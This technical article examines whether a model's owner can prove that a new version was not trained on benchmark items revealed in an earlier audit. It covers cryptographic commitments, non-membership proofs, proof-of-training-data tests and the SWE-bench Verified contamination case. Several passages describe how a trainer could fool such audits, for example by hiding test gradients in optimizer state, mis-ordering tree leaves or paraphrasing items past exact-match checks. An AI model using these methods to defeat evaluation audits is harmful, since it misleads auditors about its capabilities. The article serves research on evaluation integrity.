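# Can a model's owner prove that it was not trained on test items already revealed?

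## What has to be proved once test items have been revealed

Developers and outside auditors measure language models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A score reliably reflects a model's ability only if the questions are new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test items, exact or altered, in a model's training data. For instance, a model trained on an arithmetic puzzle and its solution can give the right number without being able to do the arithmetic.

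According to work discussed in *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), test items get into training data mainly when developers crawl them from the internet or collect them from calls to a closed API (the interface through which outsiders send prompts to a model on its owner's servers). An auditor of a confidential model can rarely avoid using the API. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. That figure counts items sent under terms that allowed training on them, and nobody established how many of them OpenAI used.

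### A worked case

An auditor tests version 1 of a confidential model on 500 items of about 200 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 100,000 tokens in all. After the audit, the owner's logs contain every question and version 1's answers. Six months later, the owner submits version 2.

The auditor would like to use the same 500 items again. New ones cost money, and a change of items muddies the comparison between versions. But a higher score on the old items could mean that version 2 is more capable, or that its trainer fed it the test. The owner's assurance is that version 2 never saw these items, and that assurance bundles three claims which need different evidence:

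- The dataset claim: the dataset to which the owner has committed does not contain the items.
- The training claim: version 2's weights came from that dataset, from declared starting weights, and from nothing else.
- The indirect-exposure claim: nothing in the dataset, and no earlier model that contributed to version 2, carries the items in another form.

### The stakes: SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what happens to a benchmark when nobody can vouch that models were not trained on its revealed items. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Developers of frontier models routinely reported their scores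 on the benchmark. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible.

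OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models for memorised material: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 was given the description, the tests and the "gold patch" (the original human repair), and had 15 turns to vary its prompts. Each model reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier. Since GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts, a separate judge model checked the strong cases for leaks.

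OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and it stopped reporting the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* for a different reason, which was that it found about 30% of the tasks were broken.

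The probes show that some items were in the training data of all three models, but not how many points of the 80.9% are due to that. These items were public from the start, so no trainer had promised to leave them out. In the worked case the trainer has made such a promise, and the auditor has to decide what would count as keeping it.

One task in the audit, from the Django web framework, is relevant to the indirect-exposure claim. Its hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and wrote that it was introduced around Django 4.1, information that OpenAI traced to the release notes. Because those notes are separate from the test item, a trainer who had deleted all 500 tasks from the training data would have left them in.

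### Fixing the dataset

The dataset claim is meaningless unless the trainer first commits to a specific dataset, because otherwise the trainer could wait for the auditor's question and then delete any embarrassing data. The trainer can commit by publishing a hash of the dataset. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a common choice, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the trainer cannot later pass off a different file as the original.

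A hash alone does not always keep the contents secret. If the trainer publishes the hash of a whole number between 1 and 1,000, anyone can hash all thousand numbers and look for the match. A commitment prevents this. The trainer hashes the number together with a long random string, publishes the result, and later "opens" the commitment by revealing both the number and the string. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box whose contents the recipient cannot see and the sender cannot change after sending it.

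A Merkle tree lets an auditor check that one record is in a training set without receiving the billions of others. With four records, A, B, C and D, the trainer hashes each one, hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. It publishes only the root. To show that C is in the set, the trainer hands over C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. For a billion records, the trainer would hand over about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

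A path of this kind shows that a record is present. In the worked case, the owner has to show that 500 records are absent. Absent records have no entries in the tree, so the owner needs a non-membership proof and a tree designed to support such proofs.

### Tying the weights to the dataset

Even if the owner proves that the committed dataset contains none of the 500 items, the auditor still doesn't know whether version 2 was trained on them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer may have trained on a different dataset from the one it submitted for assessment.

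Training begins with a large set of numbers, the weights, and changes them in small steps called gradient updates. At each step the trainer takes a batch of text, computes how the model's error on that batch would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a step in general form as

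(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch, and s for the optimizer state, the running averages that many training algorithms carry from one step to the next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights part of the way through, say after every 1,000 updates. An auditor who holds the checkpoints at updates 7,000 and 8,000, the batches between them and the settings can re-run that stretch and see whether it arrives at roughly the same place. ("Roughly" because hardware noise keeps two runs from matching exactly.)

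The verifier has to check the initial state of the model as carefully as the training steps. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the simplest fake log, in which the trainer declares the finished weights to be the initial weights. Such a log records no training, so it is consistent with any dataset the trainer names. The initial optimizer state also needs checking, because a trainer could in principle compute a gradient on the 500 items, hide it in the optimizer's running averages, and begin an otherwise clean run from there. In Liu and Sharma's protocol, the verifier has the full initial state, including both the weights and the optimizer state, and swapping the optimizer state is one of the three ways of cheating that the security proof has to rule out.

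The hardest part of the training claim to prove is probably "and from nothing else." Liu and Sharma seek assurance that the declared input stream produced the model with no undeclared updates, and they give test-set contamination as an example of the cheating they want to catch. Test items are hard to detect because they are such a small share of the data. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 100,000 tokens are one part in 100 million. Choi and colleagues concede that any check using much less compute than the training run itself is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points, and they concentrate on larger deviations. Reuel and colleagues treat verifying that a trainer did not use a given sample as a problem for future research.

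A check is sound if a cheat can get a false statement accepted only with a small, stated probability. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The following example illustrates both ideas. Anna has two balls, one red and one green, and wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out, and asks Anna whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess and would be right half the time, so the probability of twenty right answers in a row would be 1 in 1,048,576. Ben ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

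An owner who will not show its training data would like to be in Anna's position. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) surveys schemes for proving in zero knowledge that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights.

Checking by sample also has a soundness figure, which in the worked case depends heavily on how the trainer cheats. Suppose the auditor re-runs 1% of the updates, chosen at random after the trainer has fixed the log, and that re-running an update always exposes any undeclared item in it. A trainer who spreads the 500 items over 500 updates escapes with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. A trainer who packs all 500 items (100,000 tokens) into one large batch escapes with probability 99%. This is why Liu and Sharma state their bound as a function of the number of invalid updates in the log. These figures don't show whether one pass over the items would raise the score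 much.

### The same item in another form

Even a complete proof of the dataset claim and the training claim covers only particular strings of text. Rajore and colleagues define contamination more broadly, to include derivatives and transformed versions of test data. Their example is two multilingual benchmarks, XNLI and MLQA, which they describe as translations of an English original. A model trained on the English version but none of the translations may still recover the answers in the other languages. No hash of a translated item would match anything in that model's dataset.

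In the worked case, test content is most likely to enter the training data through the audit's own log. Version 1 answered each of the 500 items, often with reasoning that restates the question, and an owner who routinely trains on logged outputs could train on those answers even after filtering out every question. Test content can also enter through the outputs of other models. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* repeats the observation that developers often use larger models to generate training data for smaller ones, which makes contamination increasingly hard to avoid. Measuring how reworded items affect scores requires experiments, and cryptography cannot help with that.

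### What dates can settle

The owner has much less to prove if it published the right commitments early enough. Suppose it gave the auditor a commitment to version 1's weights the day before the audit. The auditor had not yet revealed the items, so the training that produced version 1 cannot have used them. If version 2 is version 1 with further training, the owner has to account only for the further training, and the auditor checks that it started from the committed weights. With hypothetical but plausible figures of 10 trillion tokens for version 1 and 50 billion for the update, the further training is 0.5% of the original run. Any test items would also be easier to find in the new data, since they would make up two parts in a million of it. The owner should commit to the optimizer state at the same time as the weights, or reset it when the further training starts.

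If the owner trained version 2 from scratch after the audit, the proof cannot start from version 1's weights. The owner has to prove the whole run, beginning with random initial weights, and the auditor needs some assurance that those weights were random. In an intermediate case that seems likely to be common, the new run was already under way at the time of the audit. The proof can then start from a checkpoint committed just before the audit. An owner who commits to a checkpoint every week would never have more than a week of pre-audit training to account for.

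Dates can also help prove that a dataset does not contain a test item. If the trainer committed the data before the auditor wrote the item, the data cannot contain it, and nobody has to search the dataset, however large it is. The proof is weaker if the trainer committed the data after the auditor wrote the item but before the audit revealed it, because it then depends on the auditor having kept the item secret. The argument also fails if the item's author copied it from a public source. For example, the issues and repairs in the SWE-bench tasks were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, so a commitment from before its release would not prove that the training data excluded them.

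Benchmark makers already use a looser form of the argument. *SGAnalog* (2026), a benchmark of circuits from open-source chip designs, records a date for each circuit so that users can compare it with a model's reported training cutoff. This comparison was impossible for Claude Opus 5 because no task in the fixed set was dated after its cutoff. The two usable comparisons involved models with older cutoffs, and accuracy was not consistently better on circuits from before the cutoff. This is mild evidence at best, and it relies on a cutoff date that the trainer reports. A commitment would let an auditor check that date. Dates also don't help if the model can search the web during the test, because the source repositories are public. *SGAnalog*'s baseline runs therefore gave the models no tools.

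Rajore and colleagues write that asking whether the developer trained a model before the benchmark's release is effective for the original model, but does not account for later updates or for items leaked through an API. This is the most important limit for the worked case, because version 2 is a later update and the items went through an API.

### Routes that need no proof about training data

An auditor can avoid relying on any of the three claims by never showing the items to the owner, or by never using them twice. Neither method helps with the 500 items in the worked case, but either might help the auditor of the next model avoid the same problem. Both require trusting someone or something else.

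Rajore and colleagues built a platform for five arrangements. If the auditor queries the model through an API, the owner sees the items and the auditor has to trust it not to train on them, which is the problem this whole subject starts from. If the weights are open, the benchmark's owner can run the test on its own machines, and the public has to trust it to run the test correctly. A third party can receive both the model and the items, and then both sides have to trust the third party. The two remaining arrangements replace the trusted person with a technology:

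- A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read. Both sides send their secrets into it in encrypted form. For Llama 2 7B on a set of 5,153 items, the time per item went from 0.0530 to 0.0535 seconds, an increase of about 1%. The parties have to trust the hardware and its maker.
- Secure multi-party computation lets two parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. On the same test it took 12.3 seconds per item, some 230 times as long, and the machines exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes. It rests on cryptography, but the most efficient systems also assume that both sides follow the protocol faithfully, and that both know the model's architecture.

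Hiding the items prevents outsiders from checking their quality. Rajore and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's owner commit to every item, then reveal 100 of them, chosen at random, to an inspector who does the choosing. If fewer than 95% of the items were good, the probability that all 100 would be good is at most about 0.006 (0.95¹⁰⁰). This check exposes 100 items to the inspector. The benchmark's owner must also prove that it used the same committed set in the evaluation, because otherwise it could show the inspector a good set and test models on a bad one.

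Scale AI, a data company that runs private leaderboards, takes a simpler approach and generally treats revealed items as no longer usable. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) says that a developer's models are by default eligible only the first time one of them is tested on the prompts. Scale AI may make an exception for a major launch if it thinks the risk is low, in which case it greys out the entry and notes the risk. Version 2 in the worked case would be either ineligible or greyed out. The public has to trust Scale AI to write sound items, mark them fairly and judge the exceptions well, and developers lose the comparison between successive versions on the same items. Refreshing the items only partly restores that comparison, and Reuel and colleagues note that frequent updates take a lot of resources if the benchmark covers many fields.

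A benchmark's author can also publish the questions and hide only the answers. In hashmarks, a proposal described by Reuel and colleagues, the author publishes a cryptographic hash of each reference answer, so that anyone can check a model's answer without having the answer key. Short answers are vulnerable to the guessing attack described above for numbers up to 1,000. In *P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the problems are public, the answers stay private, and the model's provider submits a zero-knowledge proof that the model's answer is correct, which anyone can verify. The paper criticises ordinary private benchmarks because the public has to trust the organiser about the problems, the running of the test, the marking and the scores. Its scheme removes most of that need for trust.

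The method works where a computer can check an answer mechanically. Zhao and colleagues tried it on Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true) and on discrete logarithms, a standard hard problem in number theory. Much of what an auditor would want to ask a confidential model can't be checked this way. The proof also certifies only that the provider's answer is correct, and a provider could have got a correct answer to a satisfiability problem from an ordinary solver program. Unless something else ties the answer to the model, the public has to trust the provider that the model produced it.

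## Showing that a committed dataset does not contain an item

The dataset claim needs a tree that can prove an item absent, and the simplest one has its leaves in numerical order. A hash is a string of digits, so a computer can treat it as a number and sort it like one. The proof goes as follows:

1. The trainer hashes every record in the dataset, drops duplicates and sorts the hashes from smallest to largest.
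2. It adds the lowest and highest possible values as end markers, builds a Merkle tree over the list and publishes the root.
3. The auditor hashes the test item.
4. The trainer finds the two neighbouring leaves between which that hash would fall, and hands over both with their paths.
5. The auditor checks that both paths lead to the published root, that the leaves are next to each other, and that the item's hash lies between them.

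Suppose hashes had only two digits and the sorted leaves were 00, 12, 35, 60, 88 and 99. If the item hashes to 47, the trainer shows 35 and 60 with their paths. A path records a left or right turn at every level, and these turns give the leaf's position, so the auditor can see that 35 is third and 60 is fourth. If 47 were in the list, it would have to be between them, but they are adjacent.

The proof stays small even for a very large dataset. Suppose the trainer cuts a corpus into 15 trillion overlapping stretches of text, or token windows, so that a search can find an item inside a longer document. Each path then has 44 hashes, since 2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion. At 32 bytes per hash, one path takes about 1.4 kB and the pair takes 2.8 kB. Neighbouring leaves usually share most of their path, so sending the shared hashes only once reduces the average pair to about 1.4 kB. The trainer has to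 handle far more data, because the 15 trillion leaf hashes take up 480 terabytes even without the rest of the tree.

### Whether the leaves really are in order

This proof works only if the leaves are sorted. If the trainer puts them in the order 00, 12, 35, 60, 88, 99, 47, it can show that 35 and 60 are neighbours and so appear to prove that 47 is absent, although 47 is in the tree.

Spot checks are very unlikely to reveal that the leaves are out of order. The trainer can put everything it wants to hide in a second sorted run after the first, which leaves only one pair of neighbours out of order. An auditor who opened a million random pairs out of 15 trillion would have about a 1 in 15 million chance of finding that pair. The trainer could instead prove in zero knowledge that every leaf is smaller than the next, but the proof would have to cover 15 trillion comparisons and the hashing of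 the whole tree. Alternatively, a third party trusted by both sides could take the dataset, rebuild the tree and check that its root matches the committed one.

*PoT* ("Proof of Training"), a short workshop paper by Sun and Zhang (2023), gives a trusted party a similar role. A verifier such as a government agency first checks the trainer's proofs about its data and training, then endorses a commitment to the model and the dataset together. Writers or artists can then ask the trainer whether a particular work is in the dataset and check the answer against the endorsed commitment. The verifier's check takes far more computation than these queries, but it happens only once. On a training set of 50,000 small images, with SHA-256 as the hash function, a proof that 1,000 other images were absent took 7,163 hashes and 53 milliseconds to check.

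Order also stops mattering if a record's hash fixes its place in the tree. A tree with 256 levels has one leaf for every possible SHA-256 hash. Nearly all of its branches are empty, so the trainer needs to store only the non-empty ones. The trainer proves that an item is absent by showing that the branch leading to the item's leaf is empty. A trainer could still store a record in the wrong place, but it could not then prove that the record is present. An auditor who demands a presence proof for every record used in training would notice.

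Sun and Zhang do not describe the layout of their tree, but their measurements fit this one. For 1,000 images in the training set, the proof needed about 118 hashes per image with MD5, 150 with SHA-1 and 246 with SHA-256. These hash functions produce 128, 160 and 256 bits, so with one level per bit, each figure is ten below the number of levels. That is about what a thousand paths need if they share their top ten levels. An absent image needed only about 7 hashes, presumably because its path can stop at the first empty branch.

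### A list of banned records

Machine unlearning means removing a record's influence from a model after training, typically at the request of the person it concerns. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheme that establishes a record's absence from the training set indirectly. The trainer shows that the record is on a list of deleted records, and that the list and the training set have no records in common.

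The list is a hash chain. Suppose the trainer deletes records a, b and c in that order. Starting from a fixed value h₀, it computes h₁ by hashing h₀ together with a's hash, h₂ by hashing h₁ together with b's hash, and h₃ by hashing h₂ together with c's hash. It publishes h₃. To show that b is on the list, the trainer hands over h₁ and c's hash, and the person who asked for b's deletion recomputes h₂ and h₃. The proof gets longer with every later deletion, but for a list of 500 items it would be at most about 16 kB.

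With every update to the model, the trainer publishes hashes of the training state, the model, the training data and the deleted records. It also supplies a SNARK, a short proof that a stated computation gave a stated result. The SNARK shows that the agreed procedure produced the new model, that the training data contains no deleted record, and that no record has been removed from the list of deleted records.

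Eisenhofer and colleagues define security as a game in which the adversary plays the trainer and chooses which records to add and delete. The adversary wins if it produces a series of proofs that all pass, including a proof that it deleted some record at update k, while the same record is in the training set at a later update ℓ. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning. Deciding whether the adversary has won requires knowing the datasets behind the hashes, so the definition also requires an extractor, an algorithm that recovers those datasets from the adversary's computation. They prove that the scheme is secure if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and the SNARK is sound.

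The game has two dates because a trainer could delete a record, provide a valid proof of the deletion and add the record back a week later. Anyone who has asked for a deletion must therefore check the proof for every later update, or trust an auditor to do it. The same problem arises in the worked case, where a proof about the dataset that the owner committed in March does not cover data added in April. One could adapt the scheme by putting the 500 items on the banned list on the day of the audit, so that every later update would need a proof that it avoids them. However, Eisenhofer and colleagues do not discuss banning records that were never in the training set.

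In their measurements, proving absence took far less time than proving training. Producing or checking the chain proof took less than a second. Proving the training of a linear regression on 100 data points with 10 features each took 4 minutes 32 seconds on a server with 256 GB of memory, and checking that proof took 1 minute 36 seconds. Another variant of the same proof system cut the check to one second, but it raised the proving time to about 34 minutes and needed a one-off preparation of about 8 minutes. Proving the removal of 10 of the 100 points by retraining took 4 minutes 58 seconds. Proving removal by an approximate method, which raises the model's error on the deleted points, took 53 seconds.

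The largest model was a neural network with roughly 50 weights and one hidden layer of four neurons. Its proof took 24 minutes 16 seconds and involved 42 million constraints, the small equations into which the proof system breaks a computation. Proving that 15 trillion leaves are in order would take over 350,000 times as many constraints, even at one constraint per leaf.

### Zero-knowledge sets

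*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses a zero-knowledge set, a construction by Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian. Of the six ways of committing to a set that Sharma compares, only this one and one other can show that an item is absent.

A zero-knowledge set is again a tree in which a record's hash determines its leaf, but every node holds a commitment that hides its contents. A commitment to a message m has the form c = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. Only someone who knows a number e such that h = gᵉ can open c as a different message m′, by claiming that the random number was r′ = r + (m − m′)/e.

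The committer puts binding commitments on the branches that lead to real records. Just outside those branches it puts commitments whose e it knows, and it builds nothing below them, because a full tree with 128 levels, as in the thesis, would be too large to build. When someone asks about an absent record, the committer uses its knowledge of e to extend a path down to the record's leaf, and shows a zero there to mark it empty. It cannot do this for a record in the set, because the commitments on that record's branch are binding.

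In Sharma's example, a bank suspects a fintech company of training a credit model on stolen customer records. The bank, rather than the company, commits to the set that is searched. The company publishes a commitment to each of its training records, and the bank proves for each one whether it is in the bank's set. In the worked case, the auditor would commit to the 500 items, and every training record would have to be looked up among them. Each lookup takes about 20 kB and 4.5 milliseconds. That is manageable for Sharma's tests, which used linear and logistic regression on credit-card data with at most 23 features and batches of up to 256 records. For 15 trillion windows, the lookups would take 300 petabytes and about 2,100 years on one machine.

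It would make more sense for the owner to commit to its own training data and prove only that the auditor's items are absent from it. That would require a manageable number of proofs, but the tree would still be too large. By Sharma's formula, it needs about 20 kB of memory per record, or again some 300 petabytes in total, compared with 480 terabytes for the sorted hashes.

### What the proofs give away

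A zero-knowledge set takes more storage, but it reveals only whether an item is in the dataset and hides even the number of records. A sorted tree reveals two hashes of real records with every answer, and the length of its paths shows the dataset's rough size. An auditor who asks about thousands of items can collect thousands of hashes and test guesses about the data against them. The trainer can't prevent this by adding a random string to each record before hashing it, as in an ordinary commitment, because the auditor must be able to compute the item's hash without the trainer's help.

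Sun and Zhang write that people who query their tree learn nothing beyond the answer, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. That argument is fair for records that nobody could guess, but weaker for text that an auditor could find on the web and test as a guess.

The hash chain reveals less about the training data. Its proofs contain hashes of other deleted records, which in the worked example would be the auditor's own items. The checker also learns whether an update added or removed data. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave a formal definition of privacy to future work.

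Sharma's full protocol leaks more than the zero-knowledge set it uses. The trainer publishes one commitment per training record, and the same record must always give the same commitment so that the bank can match them. Anyone with a candidate record can therefore compute its commitment and look for it in the published list. The thesis proves that the protocol is zero-knowledge, but the proof treats the list as already public, so it doesn't cover what the list reveals.

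### What counts as the same record

All of these schemes look for exact matches, so a great deal depends on what the trainer hashes. Consider this item, whose answer is 1,750:

"Mira fills 12 jars with 250 grams of honey each and sells 5 of them. How many grams of honey does she have left?"

If each record is a whole web page and the item sits in the middle of one, the tree contains the hash of the page but not the hash of the item. The trainer could then correctly prove that the item's hash is absent, even though the dataset contains the item. The same would happen if a page contained only the item and one extra space, because the space changes the hash.

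Normalising the text before hashing fixes the problem with the space. The trainer and the auditor might agree to put everything in lower case, reduce every gap to one space and delete the punctuation. This loses some precision with mathematics and code, where "2.5" would become "25" and "x = −3" would become "x = 3". Normalising also doesn't remove the other text on the page.

Overlapping windows deal with the rest of the page. The trainer hashes the first ten words of a document, then words 2 to 11, then words 3 to 12, and so on to the end. The item has 24 words and therefore 15 windows of ten. The auditor asks about each of them, and an exact copy matches all 15 wherever it stands in a longer document. (Real schemes would probably count tokens instead of words, and both sides would have to divide the text in the same way.)

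A few small edits can remove all of these matches. If a copy has "syrup" instead of "honey" in both places, the only window that still matches is "each and sells 5 of them how many grams of". If Mira also "eats" 5 of the jars instead of selling them, no window matches, though the answer is still 1,750. Someone who can choose which words to change needs only n/w changes, rounded down, to hide a text of n words from windows of w words. Four changes would hide one of the auditor's 200-token items from windows of 50 tokens. A paraphrase may share no window with the original, and finding it then requires comparing meaning.

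Shorter windows are harder to evade, but they cause false alarms. "Does she have left" must appear in thousands of arithmetic problems, so with four-word windows an owner who had never seen the item could not prove it absent. If text were a random sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there would be 125 trillion possible three-token windows, and a corpus with 15 trillion windows would have roughly an 11% chance of containing any given one. Real language is far more repetitive than that. Long windows can also cause false alarms when they consist of standard instructions, such as a request to choose one of four options and explain the choice. The auditor should probably leave such windows out, and treat any other match as a reason to ask for the surrounding text rather than as proof of cheating.

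In the worked case, 50-token windows give 151 questions for each of the 500 items, or 75,500 in all. At 2.8 kB each, the answers total about 210 MB, which is easily manageable.

A rolling hash saves the trainer work by computing each window's hash from the previous one. For example, the three-digit windows in the text 4719 are 471 and 719. If a window's "hash" is the number its digits form, the second hash can be computed from the first by subtracting 400, multiplying by 10 and adding 9. Real rolling hashes do the same with tokens and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, so the work per window is the same whether the window has 10 tokens or 1,000.

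Rolling hashes are usually short, which makes accidental matches more likely, and people can construct collisions on purpose. With 64-bit values and 15 trillion windows, a window that isn't in the dataset has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of matching one that is. Over 75,500 questions, an honest owner would have about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm. It would be better to use the rolling hash only to select windows. The trainer could keep those whose rolling hash is divisible by 50 and put their SHA-256 hashes in the tree, which would cut 480 terabytes to under 10. On average, three of an item's 151 windows would remain, but about 5% of items would have none, and the auditor couldn't check those items.

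The proof also depends on what is hashed along with the text. Eisenhofer and colleagues put an identifier in front of each data point, because two users may hold identical data and the trainer has to know whose copy to delete. They point out that a trainer can therefore add a deleted point again under an invented user's name. The new record has a different hash, so every proof still passes. They suggest that a public log of all additions could help detect this, but an honest user might have the same or similar data, and they leave the problem out of scope. An auditor of test items can avoid this version of the problem by insisting that the hash cover only the text, without a web address or document number.

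### From the dataset to the weights

Correct answers to all 75,500 questions don't settle the training claim or show that the trainer put every window of the corpus into the tree. Inspecting the weights won't settle the training claim either. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with or without a given record can produce the same weights, so their scheme also proves that the agreed training procedure took place.

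Sharma's thesis has a proof of training and a proof about membership, but they are hard to join because the first uses commitments to the columns of the data table and the second uses commitments to its rows. The protocol doesn't ensure that both describe the same table, so a trainer could train on one dataset and have the bank check another. Sharma assumes that trainers don't do this, and makes fixing the problem the highest priority for future work.

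Sun and Zhang report that their proofs identified members of the training set with 100% accuracy, while the best statistical attack, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether it trained on a record, reached at most 63.7%. The comparison makes the proofs look better than they are, because they only show whether a record is in the committed dataset, while the attack is meant to detect whether the model trained on it. An owner could commit to a copy of Wikipedia, train version 2 on the 500 items, and still truthfully pass every absence check, because the items are not in the committed dataset.

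## Tying the training record to a dataset fixed in advance

Passing the absence checks proves nothing about version 2 until something connects the committed dataset to the weights. Choi and colleagues use the name proof-of-training-data for any protocol that makes this connection. Let D* be the dataset that the trainer really used. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

- If the trainer reports D* truthfully, the auditor accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
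- If the trainer reports any other dataset, along with the best false log that a feasible amount of computing can produce, the auditor rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. The second condition is strict, because the auditor has to reject even a reported dataset that differs from D* by a single record. It is also harder to meet than the requirement for proof-of-learning, an older kind of scheme in which a trainer shows that it did the work of training. Proof-of-learning has to withstand only cheats that take less work than honest training. Choi and colleagues offer heuristic tests that an auditor can run on a training log, but they don't claim that these tests meet their own definition.

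### A seed computed from the data

A trainer who can choose the starting weights and the order of the data has a lot of room to build a false log. It could start close to the finished weights, or arrange the batches so that the updates lead there. Choi and colleagues remove both choices by computing a random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns s into the starting weights and another turns it into the data order. An auditor who holds only the hashes of the records can recompute s and check the starting weights and data order.

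If the trainer changes one character of one record, the seed changes completely, and so do the starting weights and the order of the records. A trainer who used D* therefore can't report a slightly cleaned D, because the checkpoints would not fit the order that D produces. The trainer also can't design a record to push the weights in a chosen direction, because all the records must be fixed before the trainer knows what the weights will be when training reaches each one.

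The trainer could still try many values of r, hoping that an honest run on D would end near the weights it wants to explain. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this won't work for most neural networks. Reordering the hidden units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so a layer with b units has b! equivalent arrangements. If these arrangements are far apart, training from a random start will almost never end near a particular one. The argument fails for linear regression, where every start leads to about the same weights.

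If version 2 continues from version 1, the seed can't set the starting weights, but it can still fix the order of the new data. Choi and colleagues handle this case by computing a new seed for each new dataset. They have no such method for reinforcement learning. There, the model's own attempts at tasks become training data, and the trainer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap here because an owner could use the 500 items as reinforcement learning tasks.

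### Traces of recent training

The seed helps only if the trainer followed the order that it dictates. Choi and colleagues test this with an effect that they found in language models, which briefly overfit to text they have just trained on. They measure the effect on a passage d at checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss is the model's error in predicting the text. Suppose the loss on held-out text goes from 3.20 to 3.18 between two checkpoints, while the loss on one training passage goes from 3.19 to 3.10. The passage's score rises from 0.01 to 0.08. In the experiments, the average score of a stretch of training data peaked at the checkpoint just after the model had trained on it, and then slowly declined.

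To check the order, the auditor might take 100 passages that the trainer claims to have used between checkpoints 7 and 8 and count how many have a rise above the median for the whole training set. If the claim is false, each passage has an even chance of being above the median, so 70 or more would be above it only about once in 25,000 tries.

A similar count limits how much data the trainer could have skipped. Suppose 10% of held-out passages fall below a low threshold for the rise, and 4% of the passages in the segment do. Skipped passages should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below the threshold, which means the trainer skipped at most about 40% of the segment. If the auditor samples 1% of the data, these tests take about 1.3% as much computing as the training did.

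The third tool is segment replay. The auditor re-trains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result, Ŵᵢ, with the reported checkpoint, Wᵢ:

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the ratio is 0.02. The auditor sets ε a little above the ratio that hardware noise alone produces. Replay takes a lot of compute, so the auditor uses it only on segments that look suspicious in less demanding tests, and on a few random ones.

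### Added data

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each.

In experiments that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the skipped-data test's estimate from a 1% sample consistently distinguished even the 5% omission from honest training over 20 random seeds. The test gave no useful bound for a smaller model with 70 million parameters.

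They then added undeclared data to the first, tenth or eighteenth segment, either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub. The memorisation test did not detect the additions because it covers only declared data, which the model had trained on. But the weights moved unusually far in the altered segment, and replaying that segment gave a clear mismatch. Replay also detected an addition of 1/32 (about 3%) in a 70-million-parameter model.

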